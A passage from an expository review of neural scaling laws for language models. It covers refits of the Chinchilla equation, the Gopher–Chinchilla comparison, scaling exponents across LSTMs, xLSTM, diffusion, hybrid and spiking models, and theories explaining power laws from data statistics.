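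The tuning result makes it harder to judge whether scaling laws apply only to transformers. If an architecture shows no power law after a few tries, the cause may be poor tuning. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers, so a new architecture tuned with less effort will tend to look worse than it is, especially at small scale.

Small runs, even when well tuned, are not enough for a long forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer that differ in where they normalize the signals between layers. The now-standard version did better at every scale tested. When they fitted a separate E for each version, the older one appeared to overtake the newer one at some larger scale, but when they assumed a shared E, it never did. The predicted long-run winner therefore depended on what they assumed about the floor, which the small runs could hardly constrain.

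### What survived the corrections

The form of the law, a constant plus one power law in model size and another in data, has held up much better than any particular set of fitted values. *Skaling* refitted this form to four public collections of transformer runs, including the reconstructed 2022 data, and found that it explained at least 99% of the variation in each. Porian and colleagues used a similar power law plus a constant to predict the loss of a 901-million-parameter network from smaller runs with tuned settings, and the measured loss of 2.943 nats fit the predicted trend. Extrapolation from the runs without tuned settings was poor.

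Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list about a dozen later laws that add terms to Hoffmann's equation for numerical precision, repeated data and other choices. They also show that the valley method misplaces the optimum by a few percent even on perfect simulated data from the 2022 equation, because the valley is not exactly a parabola. This error is the same at every budget, so it does not affect the growth exponent. Errors can be larger in real experiments, as with the published runs for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, where the valley method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the equation did.

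Curves that fit the measured runs well can also differ widely outside the measured range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed 2022 data, and fitted the equation by the standard procedure. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves, depending on the dataset. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure did not reach the best fit. But on simulated data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

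An equation with five adjustable constants can fit many smooth, flattening curves, so it is a fairly modest finding that the same form still fit. To show that another architecture follows "the same law", researchers have to tune both networks well, use the same fitting method for each, and compare the constants. The uncertainty in those constants will often be larger than the difference between the architectures.

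### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on a large scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used about the same compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

With the printed constants, the equation gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 nats

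Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats

The middle number is the cost of limited size and the last is the cost of limited data. Chinchilla loses 0.03 nats by being smaller and gains 0.09 from the extra text. The choice of constants matters here too:

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| 2022 values before rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| 2024 refit | 2.000 | 1.974 |

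All three versions predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, but the refit cuts the predicted gap by more than half, to under 0.03 nats. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the refit gives an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind trained. The unrounded 2022 equation gives a much smaller model, with about 40 billion parameters.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Its loss per byte was about 16% lower on old books from Project Gutenberg and 11% lower on computer code, but less than 3% lower on mathematics problems. Hoffmann et al. warn that these figures may overstate Chinchilla's advantage because it was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include test passages.

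Hoffmann et al. put more weight on question-answering tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. The average on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning problems, rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. The equation predicted that the loss would fall by less than 3%, while errors on MMLU fell by about a fifth. A forecaster could not have predicted a gain of that size from the equation.

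The overall rise concealed some declines, several of them on tasks that sound like pure reasoning:

| Task | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics (MMLU) | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Formal logic (MMLU) | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Mathematical induction (BIG-bench) | 57.6% | 47.3% |
| Logical arguments (BIG-bench) | 59.1% | 56.2% |

These results are too weak to show that lower loss improved knowledge but not reasoning. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 35% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 7 if their errors are independent. The two MMLU declines are smaller than that, and random guessing would score 25%. Chinchilla did worse on only 8 of the 119 subjects and tasks, and the other four were econometrics, moral scenarios, ambiguous headlines and dark humour. A different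 selection of tasks would support the opposite conclusion just as well, since Chinchilla improved from 36.4% to 64.1% on logical sequences, from 35.1% to 44.0% on logic puzzles and from 23.7% to 31.9% on high-school mathematics.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of following the equation, because Chinchilla had a better optimizer, a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, a slightly different mix of data, and a new tokenizer that Hoffmann et al. say helped particularly with mathematics and chemistry. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The small direct comparison at 10^21 FLOP is better evidence about how to split compute, though it measured only loss.

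Hoffmann and colleagues list three limits of their study. They had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. The best model size appeared to grow more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, so their law may still overestimate the best size for large models. All the runs behind the fit also made less than one full pass (epoch) through the data.

The last limit matters more as developers run short of new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the 2022 equation has only one variable for data, so it predicts the same loss for a trillion new tokens as for ten passes through 100 billion. It also can't represent overfitting, where a larger network does worse because it memorizes a small dataset. And its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, when it should level off at the loss from random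 guessing. Their replacement corrects all three faults and reduces to Hoffmann's form when new data is plentiful. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. They state that each fit holds only for one family of architectures, one source of data and one way of training.

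## Whether other architectures follow the same law

To test whether another architecture follows the transformer's scaling law, researchers train both architectures at many scales, fit a curve to each and compare the constants. The same small difference can change the forecast far more in one constant than in another, so it helps to work out each constant's effect before looking at the evidence.

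### Comparing two curves

Suppose two architectures learn from the same text and share the same irreducible loss. With training compute C, the older one has a reducible loss of a₁C^(−b₁) and the newer one a₂C^(−b₂). Let C′ be the compute with which the newer one just matches the older one:

a₂C′^(−b₂) = a₁C^(−b₁)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives

C/C′ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

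This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times as much compute the older architecture needs to reach the same loss. If the exponents match, the gain is the same at every scale. If the newer architecture has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of C. The two curves cross where the gain equals 1, at C = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁)).

Take an invented case in which the older architecture has a reducible loss of 2/C^0.3 and the newer one 3/C^0.4, with C in units of some small first run:

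| Compute C | Older, 2/C^0.3 | Newer, 3/C^0.4 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.475 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 0.075 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 11.5 |

The curves cross at C = 1.5^10, or about 58. Below that, the newer architecture performs worse, and a researcher with a small budget would probably drop it. Above that, its advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute.

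All of this assumes that both networks' losses level off at the same floor. If the older network has a higher floor, no amount of compute will bring its loss below that level, so the gain there is infinite. Many studies, including Kaplan et al., leave out the floor and fit a power law to the total loss. If two such fits were exactly parallel on a log-log plot, the worse network's loss would always be the same percentage higher, so the two networks could never approach the same floor. If two networks have the same floor and the same exponent for reducible loss, the better one's total loss will fall along a flatter line, because a smaller share of its loss is reducible.

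### Early evidence for a shared exponent

The first large comparison was made before transformers became dominant. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu trained recurrent networks on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word text collection and looked for the best model size at each amount of data. They used LSTMs with two and four layers, as well as recurrent highway networks, whose recurrent structure is quite different. For all of them, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.066, to within 1%. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones but improved at the same relative rate.

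Changing the task had a much larger effect on the exponent, which was about 0.094 for predicting characters, 0.128 for translation and 0.30 for speech recognition. In speech, two systems with very different designs again shared an exponent. The tasks use different error measures, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if the text-prediction reading were right. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper, and said they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

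However, all of their language models were recurrent, so agreement among them is weak evidence about how a network with attention would scale. Even among these models, one exponent in the law varied. The best model size grew with the amount of data to the power 0.69 for the two-layer LSTMs and 0.78 for the four-layer ones.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, brought transformers into the comparison, for translation from English to German. They trained three kinds of network with about 300 million parameters each: a transformer with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the German one, a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, and a decoder-only transformer. They fitted

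L(D) = α(1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited size of the network. A single exponent, p = 0.285, described all three well, with α equal to 1.97 for the full transformer, 2.01 for the hybrid and 1.82 for the decoder-only model.

When data is the bottleneck, K hardly matters, and the worse architecture can match the better one with (α₁/α₂)^(1/p) times as much data. For the hybrid, that is about 8% more sentence pairs than the full transformer needs, whatever the target loss. With plenty of data, the fitted curves level off at αK^p, which is about 0.87 for the full transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid, so at this size the full transformer can reach losses that the hybrid can't reach with any amount of data.

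This is weaker evidence for a universal exponent than it may seem. Bansal and colleagues imposed a common exponent and found that it fitted, which is an easier test than estimating three exponents separately and finding them equal. Their hybrid also used a transformer for half of the task, and they say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures. In their experiments with data, the exponent stayed at nearly 0.3 when they filtered the text or added random errors, but it fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when the English sentences were the output of a translation model.

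### Ten architectures at a fixed number of steps

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), however, found that the slopes of the scaling curves differed greatly between architectures, and that the best architecture at one scale was often not the best at another. The results come from more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters.

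Their design differs from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's in ways that affect what the slopes mean. The models follow the layout of T5, Google's 2019 language model, in which an encoder reads an input and a decoder produces the output. Every model trained for 2^19 steps, or about 524,000, on the same web text. In a compute-optimal comparison, a larger budget pays for both a larger model and more text, but here it paid only for a larger model. Tay and colleagues then fitted a straight line to performance against the computation in one forward pass. The slope shows how much an architecture gains from being bigger when the amount of training stays the same. It is not an estimate of the exponent in Hoffmann's equation, and only the differences between the slopes are informative:

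| Architecture | Main change to the standard transformer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | reuses the same layers | 0.50 |
| GLU-Transformer | adds gates to the feed-forward layers | 0.49 |
| Funnel Transformer | shortens the sequence from layer to layer | 0.47 |
| Evolved Transformer | takes its layout from an automated search | 0.44 |
| MoS-Transformer | mixes several output distributions | 0.43 |
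| Lightweight convolutions | replaces attention with convolutions | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | replaces the encoder's attention with simpler mixing | 0.32 |
| Performer | uses a cheaper form of attention | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.23 |
| ALBERT | shares parameters across all layers | 0.08 |

The low slopes for designs that replace attention or reduce its computation are hard to dismiss. The Performer started with a higher loss than the transformer and also gained less from scale. From the "base" to the "large" size, which takes about three times the computation, the transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 nats and the Performer's from 2.23 to 2.16.

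The evidence that the best architecture changes with size is less convincing. The Evolved Transformer had a lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 nats against 2.47) and a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). But the early lead is no bigger than the random variation between runs reported by Kaplan et al., so it could be chance. The Switch Transformer led at middle sizes and then got worse at the largest, which accounts for much of its low slope. Tay et al. advise taking that last point "with a pinch of salt" because they had scaled the model poorly. They also used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule for every architecture, which could favour the standard transformer.

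The study shows that architecture can affect the return to scale, and that drastic changes to attention are risky. It can't show that the exponent of the compute-optimal law differs between well-tuned networks, because it didn't measure that exponent. Its results on tasks other than text prediction raise separate questions about what equal loss means.

### LSTMs and transformers

Kaplan et al. compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020 but did not fit an exponent for the LSTMs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted one in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained both kinds of network on C4, tuned the learning rate separately for each, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law in compute to the best results. They also trained a "retro" transformer, undoing four changes made since 2017 to the activation function, normalization, positional encoding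 and learning-rate schedule.

| Network | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. With the constants in the table, the formula gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 when the LSTM's budget is 10^16 FLOP, 26 at 10^18 and 340 at 10^22. The LSTM's smaller coefficient is no advantage in practice, because the fitted curves cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit.

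Undoing the four later changes barely altered the exponent. By the same formula, the modern transformer's gain over the retro one is about 1.2 at 10^17 FLOP and 2 at 10^22. Switching between two common optimizers also made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish many small improvements, whose value stays roughly constant, from a few, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose value grows with compute. They mention a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech.

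The weak point is the small scale of the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the biggest runs used 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The headline estimates for 2023 apply to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude more. Even the 29-fold figure may be an extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches 2.5 nats only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, more than any of these runs used.

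Gundlach et al. estimate that all the improvements they studied, including the switch to transformers, made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. When they made the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The margin of error on each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but it covers only scatter around the fitted line, not the chance that the line bends later.

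Measurements from a single network can fit a wide range of exponents. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, fitted power laws with a floor to the error rate of an image-recognition transformer. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 matched the early measurements almost equally well. The best match was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for larger amounts of data. In relative terms, that range is wider than the gap between 0.067 and 0.093. Gundlach et al. fixed the floor in advance, which leaves the exponent somewhat less room to vary, and they report that other plausible floors hardly change their exponents.

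The way Gundlach et al. enlarged the networks may also have contributed to the gap. The transformers gained layers as they grew, but the LSTM kept one layer and grew only in width, since two layers did worse at the sizes tested. At the largest size, with a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257, the table of tokens takes up 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. It takes up less than half of the parameters in the largest transformer. Much of the LSTM's extra compute therefore went into looking up and scoring tokens rather than processing the sequence. The same kind of imbalance distorted Kaplan's estimate of the best model size. Training also passed corrections back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM's input. Small networks need thorough tuning before any law emerges, and Gundlach et al. concede that better settings for LSTMs could change the scaling relationship.

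The LSTM result is still the best direct evidence that architecture can change the exponent. It agrees with Kaplan's finding that LSTMs make poorer use of distant text. But a larger study with more tuning might well find a smaller gap.

### xLSTM

The xLSTM is a recent redesign of the LSTM that can process a whole training passage in parallel. Like the LSTM, it stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a Llama 2-style transformer over 672 training runs, 380 of them for the xLSTM. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Their compute budgets reached 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, several hundred thousand times the largest budget in the LSTM comparison.

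A fair comparison at this scale needs a better measure of compute than 6ND. That rule counts the work each parameter does, but it omits attention's comparisons between each token and earlier ones, which use no parameters. For a standard transformer, these comparisons increase the 6ND figure by a fraction of about T/(12d), where T is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the width of the network. At a width of 1,024, the increase is 8% for passages of 1,024 tokens, 67% for 8,192 and 133% for 16,384. In an xLSTM, the compute needed to update the state for one token doesn't depend on how many tokens came before. Applying 6ND to both designs would leave out the transformer's comparisons, so Beck and colleagues counted the operations of each design separately.

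With that accounting, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. For a given budget, the best xLSTM also had more parameters than the best transformer but trained on a similar number of tokens. When Beck et al. plotted the loss of the compute-optimal models against their size, models of both architectures fell close to the same line.

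This shared line suggests that the xLSTM's advantage comes from needing less compute to run, which allowed a larger network on the same compute budget. Parameter for parameter, the compute-optimal xLSTM was apparently no better at predicting text. The results for different passage lengths fit this explanation. As passages grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best size for a transformer dropped sharply because attention took up more of the budget, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed.

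Beck et al. fitted exponents to the total loss, with no floor, at several fixed ratios of tokens to parameters:

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for the transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Exponent for the xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The two exponents are very close, but even a small difference would matter in a long-range forecast. By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, a difference between 0.050 and 0.047 would halve the xLSTM's compute advantage as compute grows by five orders of magnitude, and the transformer would eventually overtake it if both trends continued. But the xLSTM has the lower loss, so its loss curve should be slightly flatter even if both networks have the same floor and the same exponent for reducible loss. The table is therefore compatible with either a lasting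 advantage or a slowly shrinking one.

The comparison may be somewhat biased towards the xLSTM. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops it, and the team trained both architectures with a recipe it had derived from an earlier xLSTM. However, the transformers scaled as expected. Their optimal size grew as compute to the power 0.575, almost exactly the 0.571 that Porian et al. found with a comparable setup.

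If the result holds, a fixed-size state doesn't by itself prevent a model from scaling like a transformer, at least for average loss on web text. That would remove the simplest explanation of the older LSTM's shallow slope. The slope would have to come from how the LSTM uses its state, how well it trains, or how Gundlach et al. enlarged it.

### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to predict a random share of the tokens in a passage, which are hidden, from the visible ones on both sides. To write text, it starts with blank positions and can fill in several at once. Most of the networks in these studies are still transformers, so the comparison tests whether the law depends on the training objective.

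The diffusion objective makes even the loss hard to compare with that of autoregressive models. The usual training loss for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its average negative log-likelihood on text. This bound corresponds to revealing tokens in random order, but in use the model typically fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. An influential 2025 study compared this bound with the exact loss of autoregressive models and concluded that diffusion needed about 16 times the training compute to match them.

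Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models and changed one thing at a time. The figures show how much more compute diffusion needed at a budget of 10^20 FLOP:

| Diffusion setup | Compute relative to autoregressive |
|---|---|
| Whole passage, upper bound on the loss | 17.8 times |
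| Same networks, exact loss for the order used in practice | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with a separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with a separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with a separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 times |

About a third of the original gap came from how researchers scored the models. The rest shrank with better designs, though partly because those designs are more like ordinary language models. A block model processes text from left to right, one block at a time, and would be autoregressive with a block size of one.

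The 6ND rule also fails for one common kind of block model, which processes both a clean and a masked copy of each passage, so a training step takes about twice as much compute as it does for an ordinary model of the same size. Wang and colleagues instead counted the actual operations, including attention.

The exponents for total loss against compute were nearly the same, at 0.062 for the autoregressive model and between 0.062 and 0.066 for the diffusion models. Diffusion's slightly steeper slopes don't show that it will catch up. The fitted lines for the autoregressive and whole-passage diffusion models, if extended, cross at about 10^37 FLOP and a loss of 0.2 nats. That is far below any published estimate of the loss floor for natural text, so the lines cross only because the fits leave out the floor. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also fits compute-optimal losses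 without a floor, so the same caution applies to its exponents.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted Hoffmann's full equation to diffusion models with up to 11 billion parameters and got

L(N, D) = 2.41 + 799/N^0.379 + 4,605/D^0.378

Ni and colleagues' exponents are close to the 0.348 and 0.366 in the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's data, so model size and data should again grow at about the same rate. But the coefficients differ enough that, at a given budget, Ni and colleagues recommend two to five times as much text as Hoffmann's law implies, with a correspondingly smaller model.

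They attribute the higher constant E, 2.41 instead of Hoffmann's 1.69, mainly to the gap between the upper bound and the true loss. That is plausible, and it shows that a fitted E needn't be a property of the text. The constant may also be unstable, since it shrank to almost nothing when they fitted a longer equation to runs that repeated the same data many times.

Diffusion studies also don't all agree on how to split compute between model size and data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of corrupting the text, in models with 25 to 570 million parameters, and concludes that model size should grow faster with compute than under the autoregressive laws, whichever way the text is corrupted. It measures model size by computation per token and excludes embeddings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

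### Hybrid and spiking models

Several developers now combine attention with recurrent layers similar to those in state-space models. In the largest closely matched comparison, *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running state of fixed size. The replaced layers had attended only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The researchers otherwise kept the training setup nearly the same and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

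The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and therefore about 35% less compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. Merrill and colleagues took most of the hybrid's settings from the transformer, so poor tuning of the transformer is unlikely to explain the saving. They also found better token efficiency in controlled experiments with smaller models. The result shows that the transformer's curve is not a limit on text prediction. It is unclear whether the gap would widen at larger sizes, because a 35% saving at one size can come from a lower coefficient, a larger exponent or both.

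Beck et al. cite two earlier comparisons with broadly similar results. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found that several architectures whose compute per token doesn't grow with input length, as it does with attention, scaled about as well as transformers. Poli and colleagues found that hybrids could do better.

Average loss may also hide the most important differences between these designs. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore fits two laws for each hybrid, one for ordinary loss on web text and one for a measure, based on government reports, of how well the model uses long contexts. It estimates coefficients and exponents separately for each architecture and measure, so an architecture could follow the transformer's law on one measure but not the other.

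Spiking language models differ more from transformers because their units communicate through discrete pulses, loosely as biological neurons do. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) finds that a power law still describes the lowest loss at each compute budget. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a run with ten times the largest budget in the fit, and the measured loss was 2.76.

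At 10^20 FLOP, the best split of compute was 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Hoffmann et al.'s rule of thumb for transformers. The comparison also depends on how parameters are counted. With embeddings left out, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.75, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan et al. reported for transformers under the same convention.

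### Which parts carried over

A law of the same form fits almost every kind of model researchers have tried, including recurrent networks, diffusion models and spiking networks. This is evidence against the strictest transformer-only view, that other designs might follow no power law at all. But the form is so flexible that a good fit is a modest result, as it was for the refits of Hoffmann's equation. Beck et al. got a better fit for their networks by adding a sixth constant.

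Among designs that compete with current transformers, the exponent has stayed within about 10% in the studies that measured it, while moving from words to characters or from text to speech changed it far more. This favours the text-prediction reading. The main exception is the old LSTM, whose exponent is more than a quarter lower. Defenders of that reading can't call the LSTM incapable just because it scaled badly, but Kaplan's finding about late tokens gives them an independent reason to do so. The xLSTM complicates this defence because it also has a fixed-size state but scaled well. Defenders therefore have to judge a network by how much distant text it actually uses, and none of these scaling studies tested that on all the architectures it compared.

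The coefficients and the best split between model size and data had to be refitted almost every time. A developer choosing an architecture would notice the coefficients first, since they account for gains and losses of 1.5 to 13 times in compute among the recent designs. Growing model size and data at roughly equal rates is often a good starting point, but the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from about 3 for spiking models to several times the transformer's figure for diffusion models. A forecaster who moves to a new architecture can probably keep the shape of the old curve and, with less confidence, its slope, but needs new experiments to find the level and the training recipe.

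## Whether the power law comes from the data or from the network

A forecaster who wants to extend a scaling curve to an architecture that nobody has built yet needs to know what produces the exponent. If the statistics of text produce it, any network that learns text well enough should have the same exponent, which is the text-prediction reading. If a component of the network produces it, the exponent should last only as long as designers keep that component. That wouldn't necessarily make the transformer-only reading right, because transformers, LSTMs and state-space models share several components, including the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

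The power law would not be a law of reasoning whether it came from the data or from the network. The statistics of text determine how hard it is to guess the next token, and many tokens take no reasoning to guess. A cause inside the network would be even less specific to reasoning, since the same mechanism could operate when a network learns to read handwritten digits.

### The dimension of the data

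*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an early geometric explanation. It assumes that data vary in far fewer independent ways than their format allows. A photograph of a face consists of thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between such photographs might come from a few dozen factors, such as angle and lighting. The number of these factors, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

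A trained network fills in the gaps between its training examples. In d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so with D examples the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates in straight lines, its error at a new point grows with the square of the distance to the nearest example, and a squared-error loss grows with the fourth power. The loss then falls as D^(−4/d), which gives an exponent of 0.5 for d = 8 and 0.1 for d = 40. A similar argument gives a power law in the number of parameters.

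Networks trained to imitate another network on inputs of known dimension followed the 4/d rule. The relationship was less clear for ordinary image datasets, although Bahri and colleagues found that using different images or adding noise changed the exponent a lot, while merging the labels into broader classes did not.

They also describe two cases in which the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or architecture. If a network's size stays fixed and data become very plentiful, the loss approaches its limit as 1/D, because the random error from a finite sample averages out at that rate. If data are limited and the network is very wide, the loss approaches its limit as 1/width. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't show that there is one in the data. The exponents for language are well below 1, however, and the geometric argument would have to explain them. That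 argument is hard to apply to text because, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out, a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth surface to measure.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that suits text better. It proposes that predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta, which might include recalling a certain fact or adding two numbers. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank.

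Suppose the skill of rank k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k². A network that has learned the first n skills still loses out on all the rest, so its reducible loss is proportional to

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + …

which is close to 1/n. The sum is 0.095 after 10 skills, 0.00995 after 100 and 0.0010 after 1,000. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the loss falls as N^(−1).

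For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. Skill n appears in a share of tokens proportional to 1/n², so learning it takes data proportional to n². The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/2), and the loss falls as D^(−1/2). More generally, if the frequency of skill n falls as n^(−(a+1)), the loss falls with exponent a for parameters and a/(a+1) for data.

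Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that met these assumptions. It contained 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with a = 0.4. Solving a puzzle meant determining whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks became able to solve each puzzle abruptly at some scale, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power laws.

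The evidence from real language is more tentative. Michaud et al. used gradients from Pythia, a family of openly published transformers, to group next-token predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes roughly followed a power law that corresponded to the models' parameter exponent of 0.083. But the loss on most tokens fell at several scales, so each of those tokens would have to depend on several quanta. The 0.083 exponent also comes from a fit without a floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues added one, the exponent nearly doubled, so the group sizes would have to match that larger exponent instead.

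The quanta model also predicts the data exponent from the parameter exponent. Hoffmann's reported parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the reported 0.28, but the 2024 refit gives a data exponent of 0.37, while the model implies 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quanta model predicts parameter exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

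This account ranks quanta, which can include algorithms, by how often they help predict a token. This weakens the link between loss and reasoning. A network would learn a proof technique that helps with one token in a billion very late, however important the technique is, and learning it would barely change the loss.

### Two measurable properties of text

Nobody can list the quanta of English, so the skill-based account can't predict an exponent from a text before someone trains a network on it. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues use two measurements of the text to predict the exponent for the amount of data before training.

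The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), so γ measures how quickly extra context helps. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), so β measures how quickly the connection between tokens fades with distance.

In a sample of D tokens, chance produces correlations of about 1/√D. A network can therefore learn to use tokens n places back only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), which limits it to a distance n* that grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that more distant tokens would remove, or (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

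reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest amounts of data | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
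| Measured, all amounts in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (twelve) | 0.147 to 0.161 (eight) |

For TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the reducible loss. The measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes more data. Some drift is expected, because the usable context eventually reaches the maximum length the network can process.

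GPT-2-style transformers matched the prediction on both datasets, and LLaMA-style ones matched it on TinyStories. In a more detailed test, Cagnetta et al. plotted a separate learning curve for each context length and rescaled the curves using only γ and β. The rescaled curves approximately coincided, as the theory predicts. For the LLaMA-style models, they lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88, although the overall exponent was still compatible with the prediction.

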